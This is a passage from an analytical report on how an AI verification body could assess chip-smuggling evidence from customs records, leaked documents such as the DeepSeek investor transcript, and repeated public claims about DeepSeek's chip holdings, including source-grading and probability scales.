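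Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to decide which ten-digit US codes cover goods used in AI infrastructure. He found that these goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025, and that imports of them had grown 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for all other goods. The difference in growth suggests that his grouping reflects a real distinction, but it still can't separate AI servers from other machines that share the same code.

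Estimates of server numbers based on trade values depend heavily on the assumed price per server, as trade between Taiwan and Malaysia shows. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.874 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. If the $402 million was all ordinary equipment and that trade stayed constant, about $1.47 billion was new AI servers. At TechSpot's price of $260,000, that would be roughly 5,700 servers. But Malaysian customs valued 30 AI servers it seized in October 2026 at about $12.1 million, or roughly $400,000 each, which would reduce the estimate to about 3,700.

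The assumption about ordinary equipment is also doubtful, because the same exports were worth $3.4 million in March 2023. If that is the better baseline, the lower price gives an estimate of 7,200 servers, almost double the earlier 3,700, with no change in the customs figure for March 2025.

### Comparing the two ends of a route

An analyst can compare what one country records as exports with what the other records as imports, a method known as mirror statistics. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a page that collects its research, summarises such a comparison for servers sent from Malaysia to China in 2024 and 2025:

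- China's recorded imports: $3.8 billion
- Malaysia's recorded exports: $0.6 billion
- Difference: $3.2 billion

Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values usually don't. Raising Malaysia's figure by 10% to allow for this gives $0.66 billion and still leaves a gap of more than $3.1 billion.

A larger innocent explanation for mismatched trade records is that importing countries generally record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the destination they know of. If a Malaysian factory sold servers to a Hong Kong dealer who resold them in Shenzhen, China could record an import from Malaysia and Malaysia an export to Hong Kong. Malaysia might also leave out goods that only passed through a free-trade zone. An analyst could look for the missing servers in Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and Singapore, though many of the servers in those exports would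 have stayed in Hong Kong or Singapore.

Smuggling would produce the same pattern. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that the 30 seized servers were bound for another Asian country and that someone had falsely declared them as electric components. A smuggler has a strong reason to disguise servers leaving Malaysia, because Malaysia requires permits for them. The Chinese buyer has less reason to disguise them, because selling such chips inside China is not illegal.

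Epoch AI describes the figures as "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggling, which is as strong a claim as the data support. A verification body could investigate further by asking Malaysia for the customs declarations behind its $0.6 billion figure and China for those behind its $3.8 billion figure.

### Where the chips end up

Epoch AI launched an explorer of AI chip imports in October 2026 and updated the database in November. The explorer uses customs records from around the world to estimate each country's share of AI compute. Customs records don't cover chips that China makes and keeps, so the estimates also require figures for domestic production. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

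Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investor newsletter, reproduces more of the results. The American share was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips were weaker on average. An error in identifying chip models would therefore distort the compute shares even if the chip counts were right.

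Re-exports are another source of error. Mexico imported $28.4 billion of computer servers from Taiwan, according to S&P Global (2026), and it also exports many servers. Adding up every country's imports would count a server twice if it went from Taiwan to Mexico and then to the United States. To avoid this, analysts have to subtract exports, but when imports and exports are nearly equal, small errors in either can make the difference very uncertain. If a country imports 100 units and exports 90, and each figure could be off by 5, the number that stayed could be anywhere from 0 to 20.

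Errors like this are too small to reverse the American lead, but estimates for transit countries such as Mexico or Malaysia are much more sensitive to them. A server that entered Malaysia legally and left under a false description would also appear to have stayed there unless the analyst corrected for smuggling.

### Estimating diverted chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of China's total compute. The estimate leaves out chips abroad that Chinese customers rent.

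Epoch AI combined two estimates. One starts from twelve cases in indictments and news reports, which total about 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Two cases account for nearly 90% of this. In one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100e. In the other, reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 chips equal about 111,000 H100e.

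A simplified version of Epoch AI's calculation runs as follows:

1. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China. Three quarters of them gives 106,000 H100e.
2. Its range for Megaspeed starts at zero, since a gap between two counts is not proof of smuggling. Taking half of the missing chips gives about 55,000.
3. The other ten cases add about 30,000, for a total of 191,000.
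4. Reports are sometimes wrong, so Epoch AI keeps about 80%, which leaves 153,000.
5. It assumes that reporters and investigators have detected about 25% of diverted compute. Dividing by 0.25 gives roughly 610,000.

Epoch AI's simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that width comes from the detection rate, for which Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%. In the simplified version, a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million and a rate of 80% gives 190,000. Epoch AI based its 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This is a reasonable place to start, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. (A note to the report puts the upper end of the range at 60% instead of 80%.)

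The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles. It gives a median of 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The two estimates overlap a good deal, which is mildly reassuring, though some of the same chips appear in the evidence for both.

Other estimates are not fully independent of one another. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with an interval of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk built on that figure to estimate a cumulative total of 452,000 H100 equivalents, with an interval of about 194,000 to 1.3 million, and Epoch AI modelled its grey-market estimate on the CNAS work. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public.

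The Information later reported, according to Outlook India, that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved around 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify the report. Reporters had earlier found that Megaspeed imported 136,000 chips, so either other companies supplied many of the 240,000 or one of the counts is badly wrong.

### Two vendors, one route

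Official trade figures can differ between the outlets that report them. Tom's Hardware put Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025 at $1.874 billion, while TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $2.401 billion. Both cite the same Taiwanese trade agency. The agency may have revised its figure, or the two outlets may have used different product groups. Saved copies of the original tables would probably show why the figures differ.

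Commercial vendors' data can differ for more reasons. The table shows how three invented consignments from Malaysia to Hong Kong would appear in two databases, one built from export declarations and the other from import declarations.

| Consignment | Vendor A (exports) | Vendor B (imports) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 12: 8 servers, $2.0 million | June 14: 8 servers, $2.1 million |
| 2 | No servers listed, because the exporter declared "electronic components" | June 20: 16 servers, $4.2 million |
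| 3 | June 29: 40 servers, $10.0 million | July 3: 40 servers, $10.5 million |
| June total | 48 servers, $12.0 million | 24 servers, $6.3 million |

One vendor reports twice as many servers as the other for June, though neither has made a mistake. Extending the period by a week brings Vendor B's total to 64. The remaining difference is a consignment of 16 servers, which is the one worth investigating.

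Researchers studying overlapping routes also count different things. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, found six shipments of Nvidia A100 and H100 chips worth $642,060, bound for two Chinese companies through Vietnam and Malaysia. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS covered more routes and buyers, so the totals do not contradict each other.

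The C4ADS total depends heavily on a few records. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025. If the total includes those trades, they account for about 65% of it. Some high-value entries also lacked weights, freight or insurance costs, and had suspiciously round import values. A verification body should check such entries before adding them up.

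### Letting others check the record

A database vendor can correct or delete entries at any time and may not tell subscribers. Someone who repeats a search a year later could get a different answer and have no way to tell whether the investigator made a mistake. Free data can change too. *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by You, Somala and Edelman, describes a sister dataset to Epoch AI's import database. Epoch AI updates the dataset's file daily, but anyone may download and redistribute it. Investigators can therefore publish the exact version they used, which subscribers to a paid database may not have the right to do.

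| Remedy | What it achieves | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Download the relevant entries, then hash and timestamp the file | Later changes by the vendor do not affect the evidence | The body must negotiate the right to keep the data after its subscription ends |
| Save the search terms, filters, date and number of results | Another subscriber can repeat the search | Almost free, but the results may have changed |
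| Search a second vendor's database | Exposes errors in cleaning and company matching | A second subscription, which is wasted if both vendors bought the same records |
| Obtain the original declaration | Tests the vendor's copy against the official filing | Slow, and a customs authority must cooperate |
| Give the accused state access | Lets it identify specific errors | A special licence, and the state learns which shipments the body noticed |

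The original declaration can be false or incomplete, so the body may also need the manufacturer's records. For example, Gigabyte had declined to name the buyer of the Blackwell rack that turned up in Shanghai, but The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026 the company said it had traced the serial numbers to a customer in Malaysia, which it did not identify. Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack legally as a sample in late 2025, with export permits and an agreement against resale to restricted destinations. An ordinary customs entry for that shipment would have looked lawful. Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers, which would help connect such entries to particular machines.

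Giving the accused state access to the records is the hardest remedy to arrange and probably the most important. A government that receives only a total, such as "1,111 servers", cannot check whether the vendor counted a consignment twice or confused two companies with similar names. The body could negotiate a licence in advance that lets the state's experts read the saved entries in a secure room, or have a neutral examiner repeat the search in front of both sides. If the vendor refuses both, the body can still use the records to decide where to look, but it should base any accusation on evidence it can show.

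## Leaked internal documents

Internal documents can show what a company plans to do with its chips, whereas customs records can show that the chips crossed a border but not what they are for. An AI verification body might get such documents from a leaker rather than from the company. It would then have a file of uncertain origin, and the supposed author may refuse to say whether it is authentic.

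### A forgery, a hack and a recording

In February 2003 the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, letters about a supposed sale of 500 tonnes of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The American government had cited Iraqi attempts to buy African uranium as evidence of a nuclear weapons programme. The agency compared the letters' form, format, contents and signatures with those of genuine correspondence from Niger's government. On March 7 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the letters were not authentic and that outside experts agreed.

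The Xinjiang Police Files, by contrast, passed every serious test that outsiders applied, though China's government dismissed them as a smear. A group of news organisations published them in May 2022. An anonymous hacker had taken them from police computers in two counties of Xinjiang and given them to Adrian Zenz, a researcher who studies China's detention camps there. They include photographs of more than 2,800 detainees, as well as police instructions and speeches by officials.

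The transcript attributed to Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, is still unconfirmed. It began circulating online in July 2026 and appears to record a closed meeting with potential investors on May 20. In it, the speaker gives figures for DeepSeek's Nvidia and Huawei chips and estimates how many more the company would need to train larger models.

### From the source to the reader

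An Italian who traded in information offered the Niger letters to a journalist, who took copies to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002. Nobody in that chain had shown that the letters came from an office in Niger. The hacker who took the Xinjiang files stayed anonymous, but he handed them over directly and in bulk, so Zenz and the journalists could check thousands of related files against one another.

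姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, describes the DeepSeek document as a 42-page PDF. A note in it lists an audio file named "deepseek 0520.m4a", a length of about 3 hours 44 minutes and a compilation date of July 16. According to the note, software transcribed the recording, AI then tidied the text, and names and numbers may be wrong. 姚 searched for the audio and could not find it.

The meeting was already well known by then. *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026) had reported a "four-hour meeting" on June 18, and *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (Ifeng, 2026) said that fragments of the conversation had been circulating among Chinese investors for a month. The Low Down (2026), a newsletter that reported the PDF's appearance, published only selected questions and answers because it considered some parts more sensitive.

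The strongest support comes from *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026), by two reporters at the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. They obtained a record of the meeting, and an institution that had invested in DeepSeek told them that the meeting took place in May and that the contents were credible. They did not name the institution or say whether it had checked the whole 34,000-character record. DeepSeek had not replied to them when they published. Bloomberg (2026) had not verified the transcript and also got no immediate reply. On October 22, EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) still described it as officially unconfirmed, citing *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026).

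新浪科技's *交流会纪要外泄影响DeepSeek融资* (2026) quotes an unnamed DeepSeek insider as calling outside reports that the leak had disrupted the company's fundraising "not credible", but this denial did not address whether the leaked remarks were accurate. Bloomberg's sources said that DeepSeek had paused a funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by the coverage of his remarks. If they are right, his reaction suggests that the coverage was at least partly accurate, though a founder might be just as frustrated by a fabrication.

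Many articles repeat the remarks without adding evidence. For example, Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* relies on the state-owned outlet Yicai, which relied on a transcript. The newspaper's record and the online copies probably come from a single transcription, because both refer to "V3.2 Flash". This looks like a mishearing of V4-Flash, the model DeepSeek previewed in April, and two people taking separate notes would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

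### Dates inside the file

The photographs in the Xinjiang files had metadata with dates from 2018 and sometimes coordinates, and the dates were consistent with the events in the accompanying documents. But anyone can rewrite metadata with free software, and a short script can change thousands of files. Metadata are therefore most useful when they expose an inconsistency, such as a memo dated March in a file format that did not exist until June.

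The DeepSeek PDF's date proves little for this reason. The bracketed times in its note offer a better test because they refer to positions in the recording. An examiner with the audio could pick any passage and listen at the time given.

### Email signatures

Emails can contain stronger evidence. Most large mail providers use DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), a system in which the sender's mail server signs each outgoing message. Suppose a leak includes an email from a chip dealer that reads "We will deliver 400 servers on May 3". When the dealer sent it, three things happened:

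1. The dealer's mail server computed a hash of the body of the message.
2. It signed that hash, together with chosen headers such as the sender, date and subject, using a private key that only the dealer holds.
3. It attached the signature and a label showing where in the internet's public directory of domain names to find the matching public key.

Anyone with the complete message can check it. If the leaker changes 400 to 4,000, the body no longer matches the hash. If he also replaces the hash, the signature fails, because he does not have the private key.

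A valid signature shows that the dealer's server sent those words. It does not show that the dealer ever had 400 servers, or who typed the words, since an intruder may have used the account. The check needs the raw message, so it cannot work on a screenshot or a printout. Companies replace their keys and often delete the old public ones, so a verification body should save the public key on the day it receives an email. If an old private key becomes public, anybody can forge messages that appear to date from when it was in use.

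A missing or invalid cryptographic signature does not prove that an email is forged. In 2022, the Washington Post asked two security experts to examine about 129,000 emails from a copy of Hunter Biden's laptop drive. They verified about 22,000, mostly through these signatures, and could neither confirm nor reject the rest. Transcripts of conversations have no equivalent protection.

### Names and wording

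The Niger letters contained simple errors. One, dated October 2000, bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another cited the constitution of 1965, which Niger had since replaced. Checking the signature against a list of ministers could have caught the first error, yet the United States had held the letters for months before the IAEA saw them.

Wording is less certain evidence of authenticity. 姚 explains why the DeepSeek transcript strikes readers as typical of Liang, who tends to describe enormous goals while playing down himself and his company. But a forger could also have studied the fullest public record of how he talks, two interviews from 2023 and 2024. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* uses the leaked minutes to understand Liang's character, and finds him unusual among China's technology leaders. If someone had invented the text from his public persona,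 readers would only find that same persona in it.

### Does the document agree with itself?

Some of the transcript's figures are consistent in ways that a careless forger might have missed. The speaker says that DeepSeek prices its service to recover the cost of equipment in ten months, and that this means roughly a sixfold profit. In answer to a different question, he says that Nvidia chips have a useful life of five years, which is six times the ten-month recovery period.

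Other passages are inconsistent, as speech often is. Within a few sentences he puts China's lag behind the United States at 12 months, 12 to 18 months, 6 to 12 months, and finally two years. HK01's *DeepSeek不做｢更賺錢｣的公司 梁文峰四小時投資人會議講了甚麼？* reports only 12 to 18 months, so its readers would think he had been more precise than he was.

The versions differ in other ways, some of which affect the evidence.

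| Passage | In one version | In another |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that DeepSeek has | About 20,000 "H-equivalent" | About 20,000 "H100-equivalent" (HK01) |
| Model whose price fell to a quarter | "One of our models" | V4 (Ifeng); "DDCP" (HK01) |
| Speakers | Not identified, according to the PDF's note | Labelled by name or role |

The change in the chip count could matter a lot. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, but the H20, a weaker chip made for China, reaches about 15% of that speed. Twenty thousand H20s would match the peak speed of about 3,000 H100s. The speaker probably did not mean H20s, but the extra digits in HK01's version are an editor's interpretation, and a verification body should not treat them as his words.

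### Facts that were not yet public

The best way to test a leak is to look for true information that a forger could not have known. Journalists working on the Xinjiang files asked Uyghurs living abroad for the names and identity numbers of missing relatives, and found matches in the files. A forger would have needed a great deal of private information about these families to produce the matches.

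The public evidence for the DeepSeek transcript is weaker. On May 22, two days after the date on the recording, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors he would put research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) ahead of commercialization. This supports the transcript's account of the meeting, but anyone writing a fake in July could have read it. The same is true of the public evidence for the profit figure. According to EconoTimes, DeepSeek published an estimate in 2025 of $562,027 in theoretical daily revenue against $87,072 in chip rental costs, a ratio of about 6.5.

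Notes that investors wrote in May would be much better evidence, especially if they were sent in an email with a valid signature. According to Liu, more than a hundred institutions were involved in the financing, so such notes probably exist.

### What it can establish about chips

Even if the transcript is entirely genuine, Liang could have been mistaken or could have exaggerated to attract investment. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, tests several of the technical claims with his own estimates of chip performance.

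| Claim | Evidence that could test it | Present position |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 accelerators | Huawei's delivery records | No public confirmation |
| These equal about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips | Measurements of both on the same work | Reasonable for running models, too generous for training them |
| DeepSeek has about 20,000 "H-equivalent" chips, most of them newly arrived | Purchase records or an inspection | Unconfirmed, and the unit is unclear |
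| DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips but with its own programming tools | Training logs and code | Unconfirmed |

Cunningham considers the four-to-one ratio fair for inference (running a finished model to answer users). Memory speed often limits this work, and Huawei's chips are closer to Nvidia's on memory. For training, he estimates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers eight to ten times as much as a Huawei chip. On that basis, 16,000 Huawei chips would do the training work of 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s, not the 4,000 that a four-to-one ratio implies.

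The error would grow with the size of the project. The speaker estimates that training a model the size of the largest American ones would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, which is again four to one. Cunningham's ratio would raise the second figure to between 400,000 and 500,000. His ratio also comes from a model, and he has not measured it on DeepSeek's machines. But a verification body that relied on the founder's figure might underestimate by half the number of Huawei chips such a project needs.

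The transcript also does not show which chips trained V4. Huawei announced that its systems would support the model, and Reuters reported that Huawei chips had done some of the training. Cunningham notes that "training" covers several stages. He concludes that 16,000 Huawei chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of the later refinement of its models, but that this does not establish where the first and most demanding stage took place.

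He also estimates that 16,000 chips of Huawei's older 910C type would draw about 23 MW. Satellite images would probably not help to pick out a site that small.

The meaning of one sentence in a longer copy of the transcript may depend on the missing audio. The speaker remarks that large internet companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does, because DeepSeek can buy some "non-compliant" cards. This could be an admission of evading export controls, but in Chinese a single syllable separates "compliant" from "non-compliant", and the software may have transcribed it wrongly. Even if the transcript is right, he may have meant Chinese rules, since Beijing has been pushing some buyers away from foreign chips. The sentence justifies asking DeepSeek for purchase records, but basing an accusation on it would be reckless.

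### Altered items in a genuine set

Proving that one document in a leak is real does not prove that the others are. In 2016 hackers broke into the email of David Satter, an American journalist who writes about Russia, and a pro-Russian group published some of what they took. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, compared a published report with Satter's original. Someone had removed references to the US-funded broadcaster that ran his project and added articles by other people, so that independent Russian journalists appeared to be paid from abroad. The false parts were more convincing because most of the document was authentic.

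The comparison was possible only because Satter still had the original and was willing to share it. A company accused of breaching an AI agreement might withhold its original or hand over an edited one. A verification body should therefore give a separate verdict on each document and on each important figure within it. It should also ask for more supporting evidence for any item that is unusually damaging or formatted differently from those around it.

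Forgeries can also contain true details. ElBaradei told the Security Council that an Iraqi official had visited Niger in February 1999, and that Iraq thought this visit might have given rise to the reports. A reader who confirmed the visit might have trusted the letters too much. Exposing the letters as forgeries did not prove that Iraq had never sought uranium, so the agency still had to look for other evidence.

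### AI-written forgeries

In January 2026 an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to work for a food-delivery company accused it of exploiting its drivers, in a post that spread widely. He sent Casey Newton, a technology journalist, a photograph of an employee badge and an 18-page document that looked like an internal technical paper. Newton checked the badge with a Google tool, which detected the hidden watermark that Google's image generators add. The document had seemed credible largely because a hoaxer would once have needed days to write it. The watermark check would not have caught the hoaxer if he had left out the badge.

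Companies see cruder forgeries in expense claims. AppZen, which sells software for checking these claims, reported that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it caught in September 2025, up from none a year earlier. AppZen profits from concern about fraud, and receipts are much easier to fake than a company's internal plans.

A forger could easily avoid the mistakes in the Niger letters today, because a language model can look up who was Niger's foreign minister in 2000. Models also make it easier to keep a long forged document consistent. Tests based on private facts have lost less of their value, because a model cannot look up a missing person's unpublished identity number.

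Software meant to recognise AI-written text would not help much with the DeepSeek transcript. According to the transcript's own note, AI tidied the text, so a detector could flag a genuine record of a real meeting.

### Protecting the leaker

Anyone accused on the basis of a leak will want to know where it came from, but the answer may identify the leaker. Checking whether a leaked document is authentic can also help expose its source. In 2017, reporters at The Intercept showed the US government a copy of a secret National Security Agency report to confirm that it was real. Investigators noticed a crease suggesting that someone had printed it, found that six people had done so, and soon arrested one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner.

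The DeepSeek audio would carry a similar risk, because it might capture the voice of the person recording or a break in sound that matched one participant's dropped connection. The host had asked investors not to share screen recordings or figures such as chip numbers, so the company would have a motive to look for the leaker.

Publishing even the hash of a leaked document can expose its source. A company that suspects leaks may send each recipient a slightly different copy, for instance with one word changed. If a verification body published the hash of the leaked file, the company could hash all its copies and see which recipient's matched. The body can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and keeping the string secret until it needs to prove what it held.

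Secrecy can also go too far. In 2008 the ICC halted its first trial, of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, because prosecutors had promised to keep about 200 documents confidential and could not show them to the defence, although some might have helped him. The trial went ahead after the providers let the judges see the material. A verification body could similarly have an examiner accepted by both sides inspect the original document and report which tests it passed, without revealing who supplied it.

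### Using stolen material

Courts do not generally reject a document merely because somebody stole it. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court allowed the use of an American diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks had published, although treaty law protects embassy archives. In 2015 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon refused to admit two such cables because nobody had shown that they were authentic.

An AI verification body could use leaked documents only as its agreement allowed. Governments would probably insist on a distinction between receiving a leak and arranging one, since a body that paid hackers would soon lose its access to sites. They would also have to decide whether a leak alone could trigger an inspection. Allowing this might let a rival use a forgery to get inspectors into a competitor's data center, but forbidding it might force the body to ignore a genuine warning. One workable compromise would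 let the body ask confidential questions and request records on the basis of a leak, but require at least one independent source before an inspection.

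## Recording reasoning and confidence

The leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors came late in a long dispute over how many chips DeepSeek has. In December 2024 the company said it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips for about $5.6 million. Within weeks an American executive put its holdings at about 50,000. Journalists, members of Congress and US officials kept repeating both figures and adding new ones, often treating them as competing answers to the same question. A verification body would have to work out what each claim was about and who first made it, and then record its reasoning clearly enough for an accused government to follow.

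### What DeepSeek said about its own training

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that the final training of V3 cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip working for an hour) on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and assumed a rent of $2 per GPU hour. The estimate expressly excludes earlier research and trial runs, so it is neither what DeepSeek paid for its chips nor what it spent on developing V3.

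DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another. The company reports 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) and 180,000 GPU hours per trillion, which makes 2.664 million GPU hours for the main stage. Spread over 2,048 chips, that is about 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that the stage took less than two months. However, a company could also invent figures that are consistent.

Outsiders have tried to check the total. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to a model of V3's size and gets about 2.5 million GPU hours. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) uses similar arithmetic and gets 2,000 to 2,500 chips. Anyone can confirm the model's size by downloading it, but DeepSeek is the only source for how much text the model was trained on. The calculations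 also can't show that the chips were H800s, because an H100 has the same peak speed.

In September 2025 DeepSeek added that training its R1 model, mainly on H800s, had cost $294,000, according to the Russian technology site CNews's *Невзирая на санкции и запреты* (2026). That sum covers the further training that turned V3 into R1. At $2 an hour, it would buy 147,000 GPU hours.

### Where the 50,000 came from

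In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that his "understanding" was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, as Fortune (2025) reported. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" but gave no further information.

On January 31, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates*, published by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, that they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 "Hopper" chips. They warned that this did not mean 50,000 H100s, since Nvidia's Hopper generation also includes the H800 and the much weaker H20. Heise gives SemiAnalysis's breakdown as 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 older A100s, and suggests that Wang may have confused Hopper chips with H100s.

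The confusion roughly doubles the estimate. If each H20 counts as 15% of an H100, the 50,000 Hopper chips are equivalent to 10,000 + 10,000 + 4,500, or 24,500 H100e.

Others then repeated the estimate with less caution or in more official settings. *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed*, in Tom's Hardware, changed "we believe" to "a finding" that the company "has a fleet" of 50,000. A US House committee put the number at no fewer than 60,000 Nvidia processors, which Claims Journal (2025) traces to SemiAnalysis. In his testimony to Congress, *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive* (2025), Greg Allen of the think tank CSIS gave the same breakdown and noted that SemiAnalysis had relied on anonymous industry sources. A reader who found the estimate in a trade publication, a congressional report and expert testimony would still have only one source for it.

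Allen carefully distinguished the final V3 run from DeepSeek's total holdings, but he told Congress that the 2.788 million hours left out post-training, the refinement that follows the main stage. The table in DeepSeek's paper includes 5,000 hours for it. The error is small, but an investigator who cited the testimony without checking the paper would repeat it.

### Official statements

The House Select Committee on the CCP made its claims about DeepSeek's chips firmer without any new evidence. In April 2025, its report *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) stated that DeepSeek "reportedly" used tens of thousands of chips that are "currently restricted". That could be true even if DeepSeek had broken no rule, since Chinese firms could legally buy H800s until October 2023. Nine days later, the committee's newsletter *The Select* (2025) described the report as revealing that chips "were illicitly diverted".

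In a January 2026 letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) cited internal Nvidia records, according to which V3 had needed only 2.788 million H800 hours. Nvidia makes the chip, but its staff probably copied the quoted sentence from the abstract of DeepSeek's paper, where it appears word for word, so the records are probably not independent confirmation. The letter also cites the committee's own 2025 report to support its statement that DeepSeek runs on restricted chips.

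Nvidia, which had an interest in the opposite conclusion, said in January 2025 that DeepSeek's work complied fully with export rules (Saleem, *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*).

The next claim concerned Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. On February 23, 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew, according to The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. According to the Russian outlet The Insider, press reports had already alleged in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells. The official may have had separate intelligence or relied on the same people as the reporters.

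The table sorts the main claims by the question each one answers.

| Claim | Question it answers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s, $5.6 million | What did V3's final training use? | DeepSeek |
| $294,000 | What did R1's further training cost? | DeepSeek |
| 50,000 Hopper chips | How many chips of that generation could DeepSeek and its parent use in early 2025? | SemiAnalysis's anonymous sources |
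| 60,000 chips | The same, with older A100s added | The same sources |
| Blackwells in Inner Mongolia | Which chips trained the 2026 model, and where? | An unnamed US official |

DeepSeek could have trained V3 on 2,048 H800s while having 50,000 chips for other work, so the two best-known numbers could both be correct.

### Counting one report three times

Suppose a body wants to know whether DeepSeek had at least 10,000 H100s in early 2025. Before reading any reports, it puts the chance at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. It also thinks that a report like SemiAnalysis's is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each such independent report would then multiply the odds by four. These figures are invented for illustration.

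| Reports counted as independent | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| SemiAnalysis | 4 to 4 | 50% |
| SemiAnalysis and the House committee | 16 to 4 | 80% |
| SemiAnalysis, the committee and CSIS | 64 to 4 | 94% |

If the committee and Allen only passed on SemiAnalysis's estimate, the correct probability is 50%. The body would have turned an even chance into near certainty by counting one report three times. If the committee did some checking of its own, its report might justify a multiplier of 1.5, which would raise the probability to 60%.

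The simplest protection against double counting is an "origin" column in the body's list of sources, where the analyst records what each source relied on. Entries with the same origin count as one source.

Many intelligence and police services also grade their sources. NATO countries use a code that rates the source's reliability from A to F and the information's credibility from 1 to 6, where F and 6 mean that the analyst cannot judge. The best credibility grade, 1, is for information that other independent sources confirm, so an analyst who mistook the committee's figure of 60,000 for independent confirmation would give SemiAnalysis's estimate a 1.

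### Words for probability

In 1951 American analysts described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

Intelligence services now define such words on set scales. The US scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies. The British scale is in the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

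| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

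An international body could not use both the American and British scales for describing probability, because an American analyst would call a 40% chance "unlikely" and a British one would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds more worrying.

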